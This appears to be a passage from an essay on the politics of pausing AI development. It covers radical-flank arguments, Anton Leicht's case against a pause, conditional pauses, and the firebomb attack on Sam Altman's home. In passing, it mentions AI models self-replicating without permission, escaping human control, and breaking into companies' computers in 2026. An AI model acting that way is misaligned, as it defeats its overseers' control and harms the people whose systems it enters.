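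Campaigners also think the public would support drastic action if it knew what people in the industry believe. Coxon warned that those people think AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had worked at Anthropic, so he could say this with more authority than a protester.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* accepts that the danger is real but argues against leading with it in public. It cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even though campaigners were talking about extinction more. The fall suggests that repeating the warning isn't enough to keep people worried, but it doesn't show that the warnings backfired, because people may have got used to chatbots.

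The same article credits ControlAI's team of three with using the extinction argument to persuade more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures publicly. Bluntness may therefore work better in meetings with legislators than on posters, which would matter a great deal because legislators hold the veto. But a politician who backs safety measures does not necessarily back a ban, and risks little by signing a public statement.

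### Leicht's case against the pause movement

Anton Leicht argued in March 2026 that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause. He is a fellow at Carnegie (ChinaTalk, *How AI becomes a political crisis*) and used to work in German politics and lobbying (Roots of Progress, *Anton Leicht*).

Part of Leicht's case depends on a fairly optimistic view of how AI is being developed now. He likes that competing private companies, mostly in democracies, lead the work, and that they need enormous data centres, which governments can find and regulate. He fears that a pause would end this arrangement and that whoever restarted the work would be harder to control. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply by a supporter of a pause, objects that a pause is meant to gain time to make AI safer, and that it hardly matters who leads the race if it ends in extinction. The two sides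 are unlikely to persuade each other unless they first agree on how dangerous the present path is.

His political arguments don't depend on that optimism. He claims that the pause movement has no moderate wing to help, that moderates will gain by attacking it, and that a watered-down pause could be worse than none.

### Whether there were moderates to help

A radical flank effect needs moderates who share the radicals' broad goals but want softer means. Leicht saw no such moderates in the debate over the data centre moratorium. The moratorium appealed to populists on the left and right, while centrist senators rejected its whole premise.

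That was out of date within months. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the AI employees' July statement, which asked for ways to control the pace of AI research. The policy writer Dean Ball, whose objections to a unilateral pause Leicht had cited, signed too. In remarks quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Ball says he has in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. By December a draft bill in Congress would have allowed limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. All of these proposals are milder versions of a pause.

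The premise was doubtful even in March, because Leicht had a moderate programme of his own. He wanted transparency rules and whistleblower protection first, then independent assessment of AI companies, and finally narrow laws to fix the problems the assessors found. A legislator who feared catastrophe but was unwilling to stop the industry could choose this programme instead of a pause, though Leicht wouldn't call it a gentler version of one. He also grants that "you always need overreaching solutions to contrast effective interventions against".

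The arrival of moderates shows only that a flank effect was possible. The employees had reasons of their own, and what they saw at work may have alarmed them without a protest movement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one signatory from OpenAI, Leo Gao, who compared the coming acceleration in AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

Some campaigners were unimpressed by the letter. The AI Daily Brief reports that some people saw it as vindication, while others thought it still played down the problem.

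### Who loses when moderates attack the pause

Leicht expected politicians to condemn the moratorium because that would be an easy way to show that their own AI proposals weren't hostile to growth or technology. He wrote that this couldn't possibly have been what pause advocates intended.

Leicht is right about advocates who want only a pause. But if condemning the call for a moratorium helps a senator pass a testing law, that call has helped the moderates. The Austrian climate experiment also suggests this, since moderates gained only when they distanced themselves from the radicals. Leicht describes this outcome as a failure of the flank strategy, but it would be a positive radical flank effect in Gupta's narrow sense, with moderates gaining and radicals losing.

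There is little sign so far of a radical flank effect, since the sponsors of the 2026 bills hardly mentioned a ban when they explained the bills in public.

Leicht also predicted that moderates who borrowed from the movement would take its popular complaints about jobs and leave out catastrophic risk. The main federal safety bills did the reverse, focusing on dangerous models and how to test them. But these bills are a biased sample, because a list of safety bills would exclude a bill about jobs.

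His worry about mixed coalitions is more convincing. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the climate movement succeeded partly by uniting different groups and connecting immediate harms, such as traffic pollution, to the long-term danger. That works well for climate because almost any law that cuts emissions helps. But a law that protects jobs or lowers electricity bills near data centres could pass with the AI safety movement's help and do nothing about a model that escapes human control.

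### Whether a weak pause would be worse than none

Leicht thinks a pause would pass only if many groups with different complaints about AI formed a coalition. They would want a victory before the next presidential primaries, and an American law is much quicker to pass than a treaty. Congress might therefore halt development at home and leave an international agreement for later. Money, researchers and computing power would move abroad, and a single country that refused to join could become the new centre of AI development.

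*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* predicts that American national security officials would oppose a pause that bound only the United States, leading the president to veto it or seek an international agreement. It also argues that Leicht's fear requires an odd combination, in which safety campaigners are influential enough to make a pause popular but not to decide what it contains.

In the discussion that followed, Leicht answered that this combination is quite likely, and his argument is the stronger one. A small group can help spread a slogan and still lose the negotiation over the details to larger lobbies. He also pointed out that the veto argument works only if officials can delay a popular law while they negotiate with other countries but cannot stop it.

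One participant noted that the moratorium bill already banned exports of AI chips to countries without comparable safeguards, so it hadn't dropped the international side. Leicht had addressed this in his essay, arguing that an export ban doesn't reach the chips other countries already have and that manufacturers can move over time.

No country has enacted a national pause, so Leicht's prediction remains untested. The drafts that followed don't fit it very well, since the ban that Sanders and Casar proposed in September and Casar's narrower version are both closer to the safety campaigners' concerns than the March moratorium was. But neither has been through the bargaining that worries Leicht. Local moratoriums on data centres fit his argument better, because a company can often settle those disputes without making AI any safer.

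Incomplete pauses carry another risk, even if no one moves abroad. If a law stopped large training runs but allowed work on better algorithms and chips, developers could make a sudden leap when the pause ended. But even a flawed American halt would show other governments that Washington took the danger seriously, and might start treaty talks. Someone could want a worldwide pause and still be unsure whether to campaign for one, because the campaign might produce a different policy.

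### Campaigners who don't want a compromise

Many campaigners reject the assumption, made so far in this argument, that a moderate law would count as a success. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* calls transparency and auditing "clearly inadequate" and asks what a government would do after an audit showed a system was too dangerous.

Leicht's plan has a gap here, because it leaves the final step open. A reporting law could give officials good warning of a dangerous model but no power to stop its release. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would partly fill the gap by letting the government keep such a model off the market. They would do less about a model that a company used only internally.

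Other supporters of a pause are more flexible. The same reply says that some would gladly accept any slowdown a data centre moratorium produced, and da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI would switch to a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared.

Switching demands may be harder than it sounds. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argues that people join movements for specific demands, so changing the demand can feel like betrayal and split the group. Fournes sees the same stubbornness as an advantage, because politicians can't easily take over a movement that formed around one precise request. Both are plausible, and together they suggest that PauseAI's leaders could back a testing law and find that their members won't follow.

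Absolutists also have a reason to dislike modest laws, because such laws may satisfy the public. Voters may hear about a new AI safety law, assume the government has dealt with the problem and lose interest, much as many did when nuclear tests moved underground after 1963. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticises Anthropic's chief executive for predicting a possible catastrophe and then proposing to start with transparency rules like those in California and New York, and says his proposals "read like they were written for a different world".

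The pressure for stronger rules didn't ease in the year after California's law. New York and Illinois passed laws too, and the employees' statement, the federal bills and the proposed ban on superintelligence all followed in 2026. But AI systems also broke into other companies' computers that summer, which would have kept people worried under almost any law. A year without such incidents would better test whether modest rules reduce the pressure for stronger ones.

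### A pause that depends on test results

A conditional pause falls between an immediate halt and a reporting law. Developers could go on improving their models until tests revealed a specified danger, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running without its developer's permission. They would then have to stop until they could show that continuing was safe.

A pause triggered by a failed test is easier to agree on than an immediate pause, because people who disagree about how dangerous today's models are can still agree not to build one that fails the test. It also doesn't require companies to stop anything they are already doing, and it lets researchers study more capable models before the halt. But it is hard to put in a slogan, and companies will dispute where the threshold should be and whether they have crossed it. Treaties also take years to negotiate,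 so if governments wait for a failed test before they start talking, the pause may come too late.

Parts of the industry now accept something close to this. In a statement quoted by da Rui and Fournes, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI. A 2026 report described by Fudan University took a similar position. It argued that one laboratory would achieve little by stopping alone, and proposed that leading laboratories in several countries stop together, with verification.

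PauseAI also wants an international agreement with verification, so the main remaining disagreement is about when the pause should begin. That disagreement is still large, because a company that supports a pause at some future threshold can keep building until then and has an interest in setting the threshold high. The economic objections would also remain. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and investors would have much the same reason to resist a pause after a failed test as before one.

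A testing law would create the tests that a conditional pause depends on. This helps moderates by giving supporters of a pause a good reason to back the law, but it also gives opponents of a pause an equally good reason to vote against it. Moderates who want testing for its own sake may therefore prefer not to mention a pause at all.

### Keeping a distance without condemning anyone

Moderates can decline to join a pause campaign without denouncing it. Fournes says that people like Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose research led to modern AI, keep some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle-ground position. This deprives PauseAI of some visible support, but it may let Bengio reach officials who wouldn't meet a protest group.

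Moderates who work with AI companies have a more practical reason to stay away from protests. They depend on the companies' staff to explain how the models work and to adopt safeguards, and some of those people will stop talking frankly to someone who demonstrates outside their office. But a moderate who needs this access may soften criticism that the company deserves. Someone can donate to a campaign and still take the companies' arguments seriously, but the companies may doubt it.

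The Future of Life Institute has chosen to ally with both camps. It signed the September letter to the Senate alongside moderate groups and, according to Goldman, is PauseAI's largest single funder. This makes it even harder for a sceptical senator to separate the two camps.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a firebomb. Police arrested a 20-year-old man and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Goldman reports that the man also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building.

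The suspect had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and said he had posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. He had never held a role in the group or attended its events. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) quoted Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI".

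Stop AI, the group that had blocked OpenAI's entrance, also condemned the violence. It said the suspect had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and had stopped posting after being told it would.

Stop AI could less easily distance itself. Its two founders had come from PauseAI, and Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman that she had thrown them out because they wanted to break the law. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that one of the founders had threatened to murder people at its offices. Stop AI says it removed both men that year and has always been nonviolent.

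Some critics blamed the wider movement. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence, but that apocalyptic language can still radicalise young and anxious people. But Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, warned against lumping violent groups together with those that want regulation or a pause. Experts interviewed for *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) place some of the responsibility on AI's promoters, because they think that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate.

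PauseAI argues that peaceful movements prevent violence by giving frightened people something else to do. If the charges are true, the man in this case had found two nonviolent groups and turned to violence anyway. But the case can't settle whether PauseAI is right, because nobody can count the people who might have become violent but joined a march instead.

The attack immediately hurt peaceful campaigners. Elmore was flying to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and when she landed she had to answer questions about the firebombing. PauseAI US is a radical flank compared with supporters of a reporting law, but it was moderate compared with the attacker, and it suffered guilt by association.

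The blame doesn't seem to have extended to the reporting laws, since Republicans and Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act together three months later. A smaller effect could have gone unnoticed because nobody surveyed legislators before and after the attack.

PauseAI treats further violence as one of the worst things that could happen to it. Da Rui and Fournes expect the damage to be reversible if the group reacts quickly and catastrophic if it doesn't, so they promise to break publicly with anyone who advocates violence. That kind of distancing worked in the Austrian experiment, but participants could easily tell the two groups apart. Elmore expects the public to learn to tell AI groups apart too, though this may take a while because names like PauseAI and Stop AI are so similar.
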